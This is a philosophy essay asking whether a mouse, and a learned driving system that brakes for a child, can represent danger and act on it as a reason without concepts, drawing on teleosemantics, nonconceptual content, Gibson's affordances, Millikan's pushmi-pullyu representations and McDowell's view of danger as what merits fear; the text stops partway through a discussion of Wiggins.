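# Whether Animals and Learned AI Systems Can Treat Danger as a Reason Without Concepts

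## The question and its terms

Descartes argued that animals' lack of language is good reason to deny them thought and rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* recounts that philosophers agreed for most of the time since. Part of the dispute concerns danger. Animals avoid what would kill them, often quickly and well, and nobody doubts that their nervous systems respond to something. It is harder to say whether an animal that runs from a predator takes the predator to be dangerous, and whether the danger is its reason for running in anything like the sense in which a person has a reason to leave a burning house. Learned AI systems now raise the same question.

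In the first of three cases, smoke enters an alarm and scatters some of the light from a small lamp onto a sensor, and the horn sounds when the signal passes a set level. In the second, a mouse is crossing an open floor when a dark shape spreads overhead, and the mouse bolts for its nest. In the third, a car controlled by a trained driving system is approaching a parked van when a child steps out from behind it, and the car brakes. The driving system is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards rather than from rules that engineers wrote by hand.

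The alarm, the mouse and the driving system all respond usefully to something that tends to go with harm. Almost everyone would say that a human driver who braked for the child took something to be dangerous, and that the alarm does not. It is harder to say whether the mouse and the driving system do.

### Danger is danger to someone

A hazard (or "danger" or "threat") is something liable to harm a being or to damage something that matters to it. A hawk is a hazard to a mouse but not to a cow. Thin ice is a hazard to a skater about to cross it, but less of one to a gull. A full claim about danger therefore has at least three parts: *h* is dangerous to *v* in conditions *c*. In everyday speech, people leave out the last two because the context usually supplies them.

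The three cases differ in who is threatened. Smoke in a bedroom threatens the sleepers, and the alarm is neither the hazard nor a victim. The hawk threatens the mouse that flees. On the road, the moving car threatens the child, and the driving system controls the car. A state inside the system with the content "child ahead" would therefore not yet represent danger, because a child standing in a road threatens nobody. The system would have to represent something about what the car might do to her.

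Reasons have a similar structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent and a way of acting, to which some philosophers add a time and circumstances. In an example from an earlier edition, the fact that someone has swallowed a lethal poison may be a reason for the paramedics to give an antidote. The person in danger is not one of the agents, so danger to somebody else does not by itself exclude the driving system from the discussion.

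### Detecting, representing, acting, recognising

"Responding to danger" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about animals and machines comes from running them together.

Detecting a cue is the least demanding of them. A detector goes into a particular state when a feature that tends to accompany danger is present. A smoke alarm does this, and steam from a hot shower sets it off as well as smoke does.

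Representing a danger means being in a state whose content is that something is dangerous. Content of this kind, as Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, explains, is open to assessment as correct or incorrect. If the mouse represents the shape overhead as dangerous and the shape is a drifting balloon, the mouse has got something wrong. The alarm in the steamy hallway has, on the face of it, got nothing wrong; people call it a false alarm because of what they bought the device for. (Some theories of representation would credit the alarm with a minimal content on exactly that ground.)

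Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, argue that an animal's ability to sort things doesn't show that it has a concept of them. They discuss a well-known experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and colleagues showed pigeons photographs and found that the birds pecked differently depending on whether a picture contained a tree. The pictures included distant trees and parts of trees, along with near misses such as celery and a vine on a wall, and no simple visual element was common to all the trees. Many readers concluded that pigeons have the concept of a tree, but Allen and Hauser thought this premature. A person can learn to sort distributors (a part of a car engine) from other engine parts by shape without knowing what a distributor is. Someone who knows what distributors do can accept one of an unfamiliar shape and reject a lookalike. Allen and Hauser therefore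 distinguish recognising an X, which takes only some way of sorting Xs from other things, from recognising something *as* an X, which depends on how the animal represents it.

The distinction also applies to danger. An animal that responds to dark, spreading shapes may sort hawks from harmless birds very well in its usual surroundings, where the shape and the danger occur together. Its success there is weak evidence that it represents danger. Sorting correctly when the shape appears without danger, or danger without the shape, is better evidence, but still not proof, because the animal may be relying on another cue that nobody has thought to vary.

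Acting because of the danger requires more than representing it and doing the right thing. A driver may see the child, realise the risk, and brake only because the light has turned red. Similarly, a trained system's internal states may carry information about a pedestrian while something else in the scene triggers the braking command.

The most demanding achievement is recognising the danger as a reason. In *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Niederl and Virányi (2026) call this responding reflectively to a reason, which a subject does when it cognises a fact as favouring a response and responds, or tries to, because of that. For example, a person leaves a burning building because they grasp that the fire counts in favour of leaving. Cognising a fact in this way requires only a competent attraction towards what the facts favour, and Niederl and Virányi note that hardly any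 adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring when acting for a reason. John McDowell, who discusses an animal fleeing danger, requires more for responding to a reason *as such*. He thinks the subject must be able to step back and ask whether the reason is a good one.

Some philosophers accept that animals act for reasons but deny that they recognise reasons as reasons. Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, attributes this view to Hans-Johann Glock, then argues that Glock's own criteria for having a concept would let animals conceptualise reasons as reasons too. Others think the position is unstable. *Rational Belief, Reflection, and Undercutting Defeat* calls the two camps the "one-level view", on which nothing responds to reasons unless it has the concepts of a belief and of a reason, and the "two-level view", on which a subject can respond to reasons without reflecting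 on them.

### What a reason is

A tenant wakes to the sound of a smoke alarm and runs into the street because she thinks the building is on fire. There is no fire, only a neighbour's burnt toast. But a gas pipe is leaking in the cellar without anyone knowing.

The leak is a *normative reason* for her to leave, meaning a fact that counts in favour of leaving, but it had no influence on her. Her *motivating reason*, the consideration for which she ran, was that the building was on fire, which was false. The fact that she believed the building was on fire is a *merely explanatory* reason. It explains why she ran, but it is a fact about her mind, which she was not thinking about at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinctions using Othello, who kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. His belief explains the killing, the supposed infidelity is his motivating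 reason, and he has no normative reason to kill her.

Scattered light explains why the smoke alarm sounded, and the smoke may be a normative reason for the sleepers to get up, but the alarm did not act on any consideration, so it had no motivating reason. When a mouse runs from a dark disc on a laboratory screen, its running has an explanation, but the mouse has no normative reason to run because the disc is harmless. People dispute whether the mouse has a motivating reason.

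Philosophers disagree about whether a false consideration can be a reason. Peter Unger found it inconsistent to say that someone's reason was that the store was going to close when it wasn't going to close, while Jonathan Dancy and many others allow false propositions to be reasons. This dispute matters little for mice, and it is simplest to use "motivating reason" for true and false considerations alike. The exclusion of emotions matters more. In the encyclopedia's usage, Othello's jealousy is not his reason, and by the same rule the mouse's fear, if it has any, would not be its reason for running, but the danger would be. Someone can therefore grant that the mouse is afraid and still deny that it runs for a reason.

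A normative reason can also exist without the agent knowing about it, at least as most writers use the term. Bernard Williams imagined a man about to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, whatever he believes, while perspectivists hold that his reasonable mistake gives him one. On the objectivist usage, which is the relevant one when a normative reason is defined as a fact, a hazard is a reason for avoidance even if it gives off no cue.

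Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact count in favour of an action. Some think the question has no informative answer. Others say a reason is a fact it would be appropriate to consider when deciding what to do. The mouse is an awkward case for this view, because it is unclear whether mice decide anything by considering facts. A third group says a reason is a fact that helps explain why an action would achieve something the agent desires, or something of value. On the desire version, the mouse seems more likely to have reasons, if it wants to stay alive or at least to reach its nest. The driving system may seem less likely to have them, since it may not want anything.

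### What counts as a concept

A conceptual capacity is an ability to think of things as being a certain way, and to do so across many thoughts. Uses of the term differ on how many thoughts are required and what else the thinker must be able to do.

In the weakest sense, an animal has a concept of predators if it can sort predators from other things across changes of angle, distance and species, and can correct its mistakes. Animal researchers often mean something close to this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they frequently ask whether behaviour generalises at the level of a category. Many theorists want more, and the same entry illustrates why. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l*, but hearing it does not require a representation of *r* that they could use in deliberate thought. Nagase, writing about McDowell, proposes that a capacity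 is conceptual insofar as its owner can improve it by systematically exploiting connections among the features involved. A mouse that simply stops fleeing after twenty harmless shadows presumably does not have a conceptual capacity in this sense.

The middle use comes from Gareth Evans, who held that a thought has parts its thinker can reuse in other thoughts. Under his Generality Constraint, roughly, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. A mouse with a concept of danger in this sense could represent the hawk as dangerous, the nest as dangerous, or the hawk as far away, even when no shape overhead prompts it.

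Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the constraint. *The Generality of Particular Thought* rejects Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one. Carruthers (2012) separates several versions and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that even invertebrates have concepts. Elisabeth Camp credits some animals with conceptual thought because they can recombine representations independently of the present stimulus, but she denies that their thought is propositional (structured like sentences).

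In the strongest sense of the term, having a concept involves being able to reflect, in language, on one's reasons for applying it. McDowell connects having concepts with being able to justify one's judgements, which seems to be something only speakers can do. Donald Davidson also tied thought to language. He argued that having beliefs requires being capable of surprise, which means registering that things are not as one believed. This requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. Few philosophers have accepted his argument. A common reply to the demand for justification is that a judgement can be justified even if whoever makes it could not justify it. Peacocke defines concepts as components of what one can judge or believe, and insists that any tie to language, or to Evans's constraint, needs a separate argument.

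The same evidence can support opposite conclusions under these uses of "concept". Renée Baillargeon let infants watch a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest, then put an object behind it. Their interest revived when the screen seemed to pass through the object. Elizabeth Spelke takes results like this to show that infants have an early concept of an object. But infants may be able to use this capacity only to track objects and not in other thoughts, in which case it fails the Generality Constraint. If they still represent the hidden object, their representation has what philosophers call nonconceptual content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) explains that a state can represent the world in a certain way even though its bearer lacks the concepts one would use to describe that way. Peacocke's example is a listener who hears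 two piano notes as an augmented fourth without having the concept of an augmented fourth.

Suppose the mouse represents the shape overhead as dangerous. If flexible sorting is enough for a concept, the mouse probably has a concept of danger, so its case cannot show that anything represents danger *without* one. If concepts must recombine freely, the answer depends on what else the mouse can do with its representation. If concepts require language, the mouse has none, and it represents danger nonconceptually. On McDowell's terms, it then also cannot respond to the danger as a reason as such, because he ties conceptual capacities to that ability by stipulation, which no experiment on mice could overturn. It remains open whether some less demanding relation to the danger is enough for the mouse to have a reason. Susan Hurley thought it was, and in *Making sense of animals* she credited animals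 with "islands of practical rationality".

Many accounts hold that an agent acts for a reason only if it at least believes the consideration in question. If the contents of beliefs are conceptual, as they are on Peacocke's definition, it follows from these accounts that a creature without concepts has no motivating reasons. Anyone who wants to attribute motivating reasons to such a creature must let perception take the place of belief.

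Trained systems need not meet the requirements of the three uses in order from weakest to strongest. An animal that could discuss its reasons would surely also be able to sort and recombine. But a driving system joined to a language model might produce fluent sentences about why it braked even though its braking depended on a crude cue. It would then technically meet the strongest requirement while doing badly on the weakest.

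Two challenges remain whichever use one adopts. First, seeing something as dangerous may involve seeing it as meriting fear, that is, as making fear fitting and not just usual. Many animals or machines may be unable to do this. Second, a system that pursues or preserves nothing by its own nature has no ends of its own, and so has nothing that can be endangered.

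## What it takes to represent something as dangerous

A wet pavement carries information about recent rain, but it never misrepresents the weather. If someone has just hosed it down, the passer-by who concludes that it rained makes the mistake. The neurons that fire in the mouse's brain when a dark shape spreads overhead carry information about the shape in much the same way. Their firing must meet further conditions to represent the shape as anything, let alone as a danger.

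### More than a signal

Most philosophers start from the capacity for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing along a street for a cat. The entry calls the paper the target of the person's mental state and *cat* its content. The person misrepresents the paper because the two do not match. A bare causal signal cannot be mismatched in this way. If hawks and balloons both make the mouse's neurons fire, then the firing signals "hawk or balloon" and is accurate in both cases.

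Teleosemantics, a family of theories of content, bases the missing standard on functions, which usually come from past selection or learning. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state in the mouse could have the function of occurring when a predator is near, even if a balloon can also set it off. Such errors may even outnumber correct responses. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) notes that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out of the eye. A mouse that runs from many harmless shadows may likewise be working properly, since missing one hawk is far worse than running needlessly a few times. Frequent false alarms are therefore poor evidence that an animal fails to represent danger.

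On these theories, though, an animal doesn't have to be sophisticated to be capable of error. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), discusses red-backed salamanders, which forage much less when they detect the odour of predators such as garter snakes. Some internal state links the mechanism that detects the odour to the one that reduces foraging. On the version of teleosemantics Artiga sets out, this state represents something like "there is a predator around", because foraging less was useful only when there was one. If the odour is present without a predator, the state is false.

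Two further abilities make it more informative to call a state a representation. First, the state can guide behaviour when the object is absent. A mouse that avoids the patch of floor where a hawk nearly caught it yesterday, although nothing is overhead now, must be relying on something other than its present stimulation. Second, several processes can use the state. Artiga borrows Kim Sterelny's distinction between *coupled* representations, which tightly connect input to output, and *decoupled* ones, which leave many decisions open. The salamander's state is coupled. If the mouse's state likewise only made it run, calling it a switch for running would be nearly as informative as calling it a representation. But if the same state also interrupts feeding, speeds up learning about the place and changes the route home, its content helps to explain why these changes occur together.

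Teleosemantics of the kind Artiga describes doesn't require either ability. It requires only a mechanism that produces the state and another that uses it, both with suitable functions. A stricter requirement makes sense here because the dispute is about whether anything in an animal like the salamander amounts to taking something to be dangerous. Nobody disputes that the salamander has a working predator warning.

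### Dark patch, predator or danger

If the mouse's state does represent something, it could mean "growing dark patch", "predator" or "danger". Philosophers call this the problem of indeterminate content, and it arises even in much simpler cases. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a type of neuron whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

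In a mouse's usual surroundings, the growing dark patch, the predator and the danger mostly occur together, but whether the mouse has made a mistake can depend on which of the three readings is correct. A spreading disc on a laboratory screen is a growing dark patch, but it is neither a predator nor a danger. A falling branch is a growing dark patch and a danger, but not a predator. A tame hawk swooping down to its owner's glove may be a predator without being a danger to anyone.

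Appealing to functions does not settle what a state represents, because teleosemanticists disagree about which functions count. On Artiga's version, a state represents what had to be the case for the activity of the mechanism that uses it to be useful. Running helped the mouse's ancestors when something was about to harm them, which favours "predator" or "danger". Others, including Karen Neander and Fred Dretske, hold that a state represents what the mechanism that produces it has the function of detecting, which may be only the dark patch. Even on Artiga's version, it is unclear whether the content is "predator" or "danger". Artiga glosses a beaver's tail splash as meaning that danger is approaching, and the salamander's state as meaning that a predator is around, but the same reasoning seems to allow either gloss in either case.

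Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests that teleosemanticists can accept some indeterminacy. A state may have several candidate contents without every content being a candidate. "Cow", for example, is not a candidate for the mouse's state on any theory. Bergman also lists three jobs that people expect content to do: it sets a standard that a representation can violate, it makes sense of the resulting behaviour, and it picks out what the representation carries information about. For the mouse, these jobs seem to favour different contents. The state carries information most reliably about dark patches, but running makes sense as a response to danger, not to a dark patch as such. If Bergman is right, the mouse's state may have more than one of these contents at once, in which case there is no single correct answer to whether it means "predator" or "danger".

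Evidence can still favour the danger reading, and three kinds seem especially relevant.

An animal may respond in the same way to very different cues. The outline of a hawk, the smell of a weasel and the alarm call of another mouse have little in common except what they imply for the mouse. If all three produce the same state, that state is unlikely to represent just "growing dark patch". The mouse might still have three separate detectors that drive the same muscles. One test is whether the cues combine, for example whether a faint smell of weasel makes the mouse more likely to run from a faint shadow. To support "danger" rather than "predator" as what the state represents, hazards that aren't animals, such as fire or a steep drop, must also produce it.

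An animal may also be sensitive to its own vulnerability. Danger is always danger to someone, so the same hawk is more dangerous to a mouse in the open than to one at the mouth of its burrow. A detector of dark patches would give the same output in both places. But a mouse might run in the open and stay put near its burrow even if it represented the danger as equal in both places, because near the burrow safety is only one step away. The evidence is better when other effects, such as how long the mouse stays alert afterwards, change along with the running. When the threat is to someone else, the animal or system must be sensitive to that individual's vulnerability. A driving system that represented danger to a child would have to treat a child in the road differently from a child behind a wall.

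Finally, an animal may stop responding to a threat once it has learned that the threat is harmless. Simple habituation, in which a response fades with repetition, can look similar, but it would tend to weaken the response to every similar shape. It would be stronger evidence if a mouse ignored a caged hawk, still ran from a hawk outside, and ran from the first hawk too once somebody opened the cage. Continuing to respond shows much less, since a tourist on a glass floor above a canyon may know that the glass will hold and still be unable to see the drop as safe.

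### Content without concepts

An animal could do all of this without a concept of danger in the more demanding senses, if nonconceptual content exists. Gareth Evans introduced the notion to analytic philosophy in 1982. He held that the information from our perceptual systems is nonconceptual, and apparently also that it stays unconscious until it reaches a system that thinks and applies concepts. Later writers have mostly focused on conscious perception.

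Opponents of nonconceptual content accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject calls the conceptual constraint, which says that a description of what someone thinks or perceives should use only concepts that the person has. The constraint follows from two ideas. A description of content should be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world, and how the subject apprehends the world depends on the subject's concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content reject only the second idea. Their descriptions must still be faithful to how the mouse apprehends the world, so they can't use whatever terms a zoologist finds convenient. "Dangerous" has to capture something about how the shape appears to the mouse.

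Christopher Peacocke gave the most detailed account of nonconceptual content. For each point in the space around the perceiver, he specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The experience is correct if the actual space fits this specification. He adds a second layer of content to explain why people can see the same tilted figure as either a square or an upright diamond, depending on which of its symmetries they perceive. Neither layer includes danger. A gull and a hiker at the edge of a cliff could have the same surfaces around them, although the edge is dangerous only to the hiker. Peacocke's account shows how an animal might represent a hazard's position and shape without concepts, but representing the hazard as dangerous takes something more.

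An animal that represents a threat to itself must somehow represent itself, and on José Luis Bermúdez's view it can do so without thinking "I". In 1992 Peacocke argued that nothing could have nonconceptual content unless it also had some concepts. To represent places in an objective world, a creature must be able to recognise them again and keep track of its own changing position among them, which he thought required at least a rudimentary concept of oneself. Bermúdez replied that a creature could have these abilities without concepts, and Peacocke eventually agreed. An animal's vision, for example, carries information about where the animal is and how it is moving.

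#### The argument from fineness of grain

Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Someone may see that two red chips differ slightly in shade but have only the concept *red* for both. Perception then seems to represent more than the perceiver has concepts for. The same would hold for perceiving the exact angle and speed of an approaching hawk.

McDowell replied that a perceiver does have a suitable concept, which she can express by saying "that shade" while looking at the chip. When Peacocke objected that one can see a shade without having the general concept of a shade, McDowell changed the formula to "coloured thus", as Bermúdez and Cahen (2024) note in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*. He held that having the concept involves an ability to recognise the shade, which must outlast the experience, if only briefly. Peacocke answers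 that people can tell apart many more shades side by side than they can recognise a moment later. He adds that nobody can recognise a shade on first seeing it, although the first experience is as finely detailed as any later one. Richard Heck argues that the experience has to come first if it is to explain how the perceiver can think "that shade". Bill Brewer denies this, because he thinks that having the experience consists in entertaining a content that includes that concept.

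Even if McDowell is completely right here, he would have shown only that perceivers have concepts for everything they see, which leaves open whether they need those concepts to see it. But the argument from fineness of grain also gives little support to the claim that a mouse can represent danger without concepts. Danger is a coarse category, unlike a shade of red, and a perceiver might see a hawk's movements in nonconceptual detail and still need a concept to see the hawk as dangerous.

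#### The argument from animal perception

Peacocke now puts more weight on animals and infants. Cats and dogs have sense organs and brain structures much like ours, so it is hard to believe that a cat never sees a surface as sloping away from it in the same sense that a person does. If cats lack the relevant concepts, the content they share with us must be nonconceptual.

McDowell accepts that animals perceive, and that features of the environment are something *for* them. He calls this "proto-subjectivity" and considers it only an analogue of human experience, because only conceptual thought brings an objective world into view. Peacocke rejects this conclusion but accepts part of the reason for it. He distinguishes content that is about the objective world from content that the subject also *conceives of* as objective. For example, a creature might be able to find out whether three things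 are in a straight line only by looking at them or moving around them, whereas a child who lays a ruler alongside them treats being in a line as something that one can check in other ways too, with no limit fixed in advance.

Peacocke's distinction, applied to danger, seems to support part of each side's view. A mouse may have only a fixed set of ways to register danger, such as looks, smells, sounds and remembered places. People know that a room may be full of carbon monoxide they cannot sense, and they look for new ways to detect it. A mouse limited to its fixed set could still represent a hawk as dangerous without having any conception of danger as something that might be present unnoticed. McDowell's argument gives a reason not to credit the mouse with that conception, but it does not show that the hawk doesn't appear dangerous to the mouse.

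Conceptualists have another reply, which concerns what "nonconceptual" means. Bowman (2011), in *A Conceptualist Reply to Hanna's Kantian Non-Conceptualism*, endorses the point that a content may be nonconceptual only relative to a particular subject. If somebody else could put it into words, the content is conceptual in itself. On this view the content "that is dangerous" is conceptual even when a mouse is in the state that has it. But the mouse can still be in that state without having the concept, which is all that matters for deciding whether it represents danger. (Some philosophers, including Bermúdez, think that the two issues cannot really come apart.)

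### Cliff edges and other affordances

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the psychologist James J. Gibson treated danger as something animals can perceive. An affordance is what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A level, rigid surface affords standing on if it is large and strong enough for the animal. The brink of a cliff affords walking along on one side and falling off on the other, and Gibson wrote that it "is dangerous and looks dangerous". He thought that animals perceive affordances directly, without first perceiving a neutral layout of surfaces and then adding meaning to it, and that they can do so without classifying or naming what they see. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, perceiving affordances would let animals act without a complex series of inferences.

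Affordances depend on the animal's body but not on its current needs. Gibson's predecessors in gestalt psychology had claimed that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting letters whether or not anyone feels drawn to it. A cliff edge is likewise dangerous to a hiker who isn't paying attention to it.

Gibson also allowed that perception of danger can be mistaken. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a strong sheet of glass over a drop and put crawling infants next to it. Many patted the glass but would not venture onto it. They misperceived a safe surface as a place to fall because the light reaching their eyes had the pattern that normally goes with a drop. Animals can also misperceive a dangerous surface as safe, as when they step onto a covered pit or into quicksand.

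Perceiving an affordance for harm may not be the same as perceiving danger. Unlike grasping an object that affords grasping, falling off an edge is something the perceiver should avoid, and the mere possibility of falling doesn't explain why. A gull can perceive that it could drop off the same edge, and may do so in order to fly. To see the edge as dangerous, an animal has to register the fall as bad for it. Gibson tied benefit and injury to biological facts, but those are facts about what a fall would do to the animal, and an animal might respond to the edge without representing them. He also didn't try to explain how an inner state gets its content, because he avoided speculating about inner states.

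He also wrote that a child begins by perceiving what things afford her and has to learn to perceive what they afford other people. Perceiving danger to someone else may therefore be a separate ability from perceiving danger to oneself. This matters for the driving system, because an artificial system might in principle perceive danger to others without perceiving danger to itself.

### Is "to be fled" a description or a command?

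Millikan connects inner states to action. She begins with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. When a grocery list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list if it is an inventory, and in the contents of the bag if it is a shopping list. Beliefs are *descriptive*, like inventories, and desires are *directive*, like shopping lists. Millikan proposes that some representations are both at once, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

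When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call means roughly "here's food now" and also "come here now and eat". It presumably leads the chicks straight to the action, without their forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and then working out what to do. Millikan thinks that the danger signals of many species work the same way, and that perceiving Gibson's affordances does too. She insists that such a state is more primitive than a belief or a desire, and not a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal, and a pure directive only if it can combine it with facts, so an animal that has them must already be capable of some practical inference.

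Artiga objects that this proposal covers too many representations. On Millikan's theory, every representation has the function of bringing about some activity in its user, and that activity succeeds only under certain conditions. The conditions give the representation its descriptive content, and the activity gives it directive content. Every possible representation would then be a pushmi-pullyu, including a person's idle belief about where an umbrella is. Artiga doubts that it would help to restrict directive content to states closely tied to a particular effect, because on the same theory a state with no particular effects to bring about would have no determinate descriptive content either. The objection is a problem for Millikan's explanation of how pure beliefs and desires arise, but the mouse's state could still both describe and direct.

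Suppose the dark shape appears to the mouse as *to be fled*. If this state were only a command to flee, it could not be false. A mouse that ran from a balloon would run pointlessly, but it would not be mistaken about the balloon, so it would not have represented the balloon as dangerous. If the state were only a description, such as "this is liable to harm me", it could be false, but it would move the mouse only if the mouse also had a further aim and could connect the description to it. The pushmi-pullyu reading, on which the state both describes and directs, avoids both problems because it lets the state fail in two ways. If the hawk catches the mouse as it runs, the description was true but the directive was not fulfilled. A mouse that gets safely away from a balloon has fulfilled the directive, although the description was false.

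"To be fled" can also mean that the shape *calls for* flight or makes it appropriate. A pushmi-pullyu state need not have this content, because it can describe a threat and direct an escape without representing the threat as counting in favour of the escape.

This affects whether the state can supply a reason. The mouse's reason, if it has one, would be the danger, not the state that represents it. The state would have to make the danger available to the mouse so that it could act for that reason. McDowell thinks no nonconceptual state could make a reason available even for a belief, because a rational thinker must be able to scrutinise the link between experience and judgement. Brewer adds that the thinker must be able to recognise her reasons as reasons. Peacocke replies that she can do both by asking, for example, "Does something's looking *that way* give me reason to think it is square?"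 Her question is made up of concepts, but the way of looking it refers to need not be. He also explains that the experience is a good reason because part of having the concept *square* is being ready to apply it on the basis of such experiences.

His reply works for a thinker who has concepts and makes judgements with them. For a mouse without concepts, we need to explain how perception leads to action, and in the simplest pushmi-pullyu states there is hardly any step between the two. The state produces running much as the hen's call produces approach, so saying that the animal ran *for the reason that* something was dangerous adds little. Danón's *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* distinguishes these "pure" states from more complex ones that allow more flexible responses. One extra condition isn't enough for flexibility. Artiga describes a rat that presses a lever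 when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry, and on Millikan's view its state is still a pushmi-pullyu. The case for a reason is stronger if the same representation of danger leads the mouse to run, freeze or take another route depending on where the hawk and the nearest cover are. Its action then depends on what it represents in a way that no single built-in command could reproduce.

### Conditions for representing danger without concepts

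We have good reason to say that an agent represents something as dangerous, whether or not it has a concept of danger, to the extent that the following are true of one of its states.

- The state can be wrong. It is in error when nothing threatens, even if the usual cue is present, and the standard of error comes from whatever gave the state its job, such as selection or learning, and not just from an onlooker's wishes.
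- It can guide behaviour when the hazard is out of sight or the cue has gone.
- Several processes use it, and what the agent does as a result varies with the circumstances.
- Hazards that look, sound or smell nothing like one another can produce it.
- It varies with how vulnerable the possible victim is, whether that is the agent or somebody else.
- It weakens when the agent learns that this particular threat can do no harm, and stays strong for similar threats that still can.

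Only the capacity for error is necessary, since without it there is no representation at all. Activity in the absence of the cue and use by several processes count in favour of a representation that helps explain behaviour. Sensitivity to dissimilar cues, sensitivity to vulnerability, and selective withdrawal bear on whether the content is danger or something simpler. If an agent failed all three of these conditions, we would have no reason to prefer "danger" to "dark patch" as the content. Failing only the withdrawal condition is less serious, as the tourist on the glass floor shows. None of the conditions requires language, reflection or free recombination of thoughts. The smoke alarm meets none of them, unless one counts its designers' purpose as a standard of error. The salamander's state can be wrong, but a fixed link from one sort of odour to less foraging would meet none of the other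 conditions.

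## Danger as what merits fear

A creature that had never been afraid of anything could in principle meet all six of these conditions, and many philosophers would take that as a sign that the conditions are incomplete. They think seeing a thing as dangerous involves seeing it as something that merits fear, which is different from expecting to be frightened by it. John McDowell developed an influential version of this idea in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985).

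### The comparison with colour

Mackie held that people ordinarily experience value as part of the world. Someone who watches a boy torment a cat seems to find the cruelty in what the boy is doing, not in her own reaction to it. Mackie thought this experience had to be an error. A real value would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that recognising it would be enough to motivate someone to pursue it, and he could not believe that the world contains anything so strange. McDowell agrees with Mackie about the experience but denies that it is an error.

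McDowell's answer starts from colour, a standard example of a secondary quality. According to *Does McDowell’s Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?* (Patkowski, 2014), McDowell defines a secondary quality as one that an object has in virtue of its disposition to present a certain sort of perceptual appearance. A cherry is red because it is disposed to look red to people like us in ordinary light. If chemists discovered that red cherries have a microscopic surface structure previously found only in green things, we would still call them red.

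Colour is therefore subjective in one sense, because nobody could understand what redness is without the idea of something's looking red. It is also objective in another sense, since a cherry in a closed refrigerator is red even though nobody is looking at it, and someone who takes it for brown under a street lamp is wrong. McDowell thinks values could be like this too. Even if we cannot understand them apart from human responses, it doesn't follow that we make them up.

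Values differ from colours in how the response relates to the quality. To be red, a thing need only cause a certain experience in certain people in a certain light. But a value, McDowell writes, is not "merely such as to elicit" the appropriate attitude, but *merits* it. His example is fear. Many things frighten people, but only some are fearful in the sense of meriting fear.

Something merits fear when fear is a fitting response to it, though this does not oblige anyone to be afraid. Patkowski, following Daniel Jacobson, explains that whether fear fits an object depends on whether there are good reasons to feel it towards that object. Other reasons do not affect whether it fits. A climber on a narrow ledge may have an excellent reason to suppress her fear, since trembling could make her fall, but the drop below her still merits fear. A large bribe for being afraid of a teddy bear would not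 make the bear merit fear.

### Why explanations of fear need merit

McDowell brings in merit to explain fear. Suppose a neuroscientist could completely explain why a hiker froze at the edge of a cliff. The same kind of explanation would be available for a hiker who froze at a line painted on a car park. It wouldn't tell us whether the fear made sense, which we normally want to know. McDowell thinks we make sense of fear by seeing it as a response to something that merits it. When the object doesn't merit fear, we can still see the fear as a misfire of a tendency that in other cases produces fear of things that do.

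Anyone who explains fear in this way must accept that some things merit it. McDowell uses this against projectivism, the view that people spread their own fear onto a neutral world and then mistake it for a feature of what they see. A projectivist can give the neuroscientist's explanation, but she can't say that the hiker's fear makes sense because the drop merits it while denying that anything really merits fear.

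The argument depends on the difference between an emotion that is easy to understand and one that its object merits. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, imagines a man who laughs at a story his attractive date tells him, then realises when he retells it to a friend the next day that it wasn't funny. His laughter is easy to understand, since he liked her and wanted the evening to go well, and he even laughed in the right places. But the story did not merit amusement, even by the standards of his own sense of humour. Fear can also be understandable but unmerited, as when a woman on a railway platform catches the panic of people rushing past her although she can see that they are only late for a train.

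McDowell must therefore mean that merit makes fear intelligible *as a response to its object*, and not just as something a person would naturally feel. D'Arms thinks Velleman can draw a similar distinction, but would then have to say which patterns of intelligible response bear on merit and which don't. The same demand is awkward for McDowell in the case of animals. Natural selection explains very well why mice fear shapes overhead, and hawks are part of that explanation. It is not obvious why the explanation fails to make a mouse's fear intelligible as a response to its object.

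### Wiggins on learning what to fear

David Wiggins defended a closely related view in the 1980s, and D'Arms classes both as "sensibility theories". Wiggins puts more weight on how responses develop. *Red, Riotous and Wrong* (McCauley 2007) quotes him describing how finer perceptions refine people's responses, which in turn lead to finer perceptions. His example is humour. People who disagree about whether something is funny can offer each other all sorts of considerations, so we can do better than define the funny as whatever makes people laugh.

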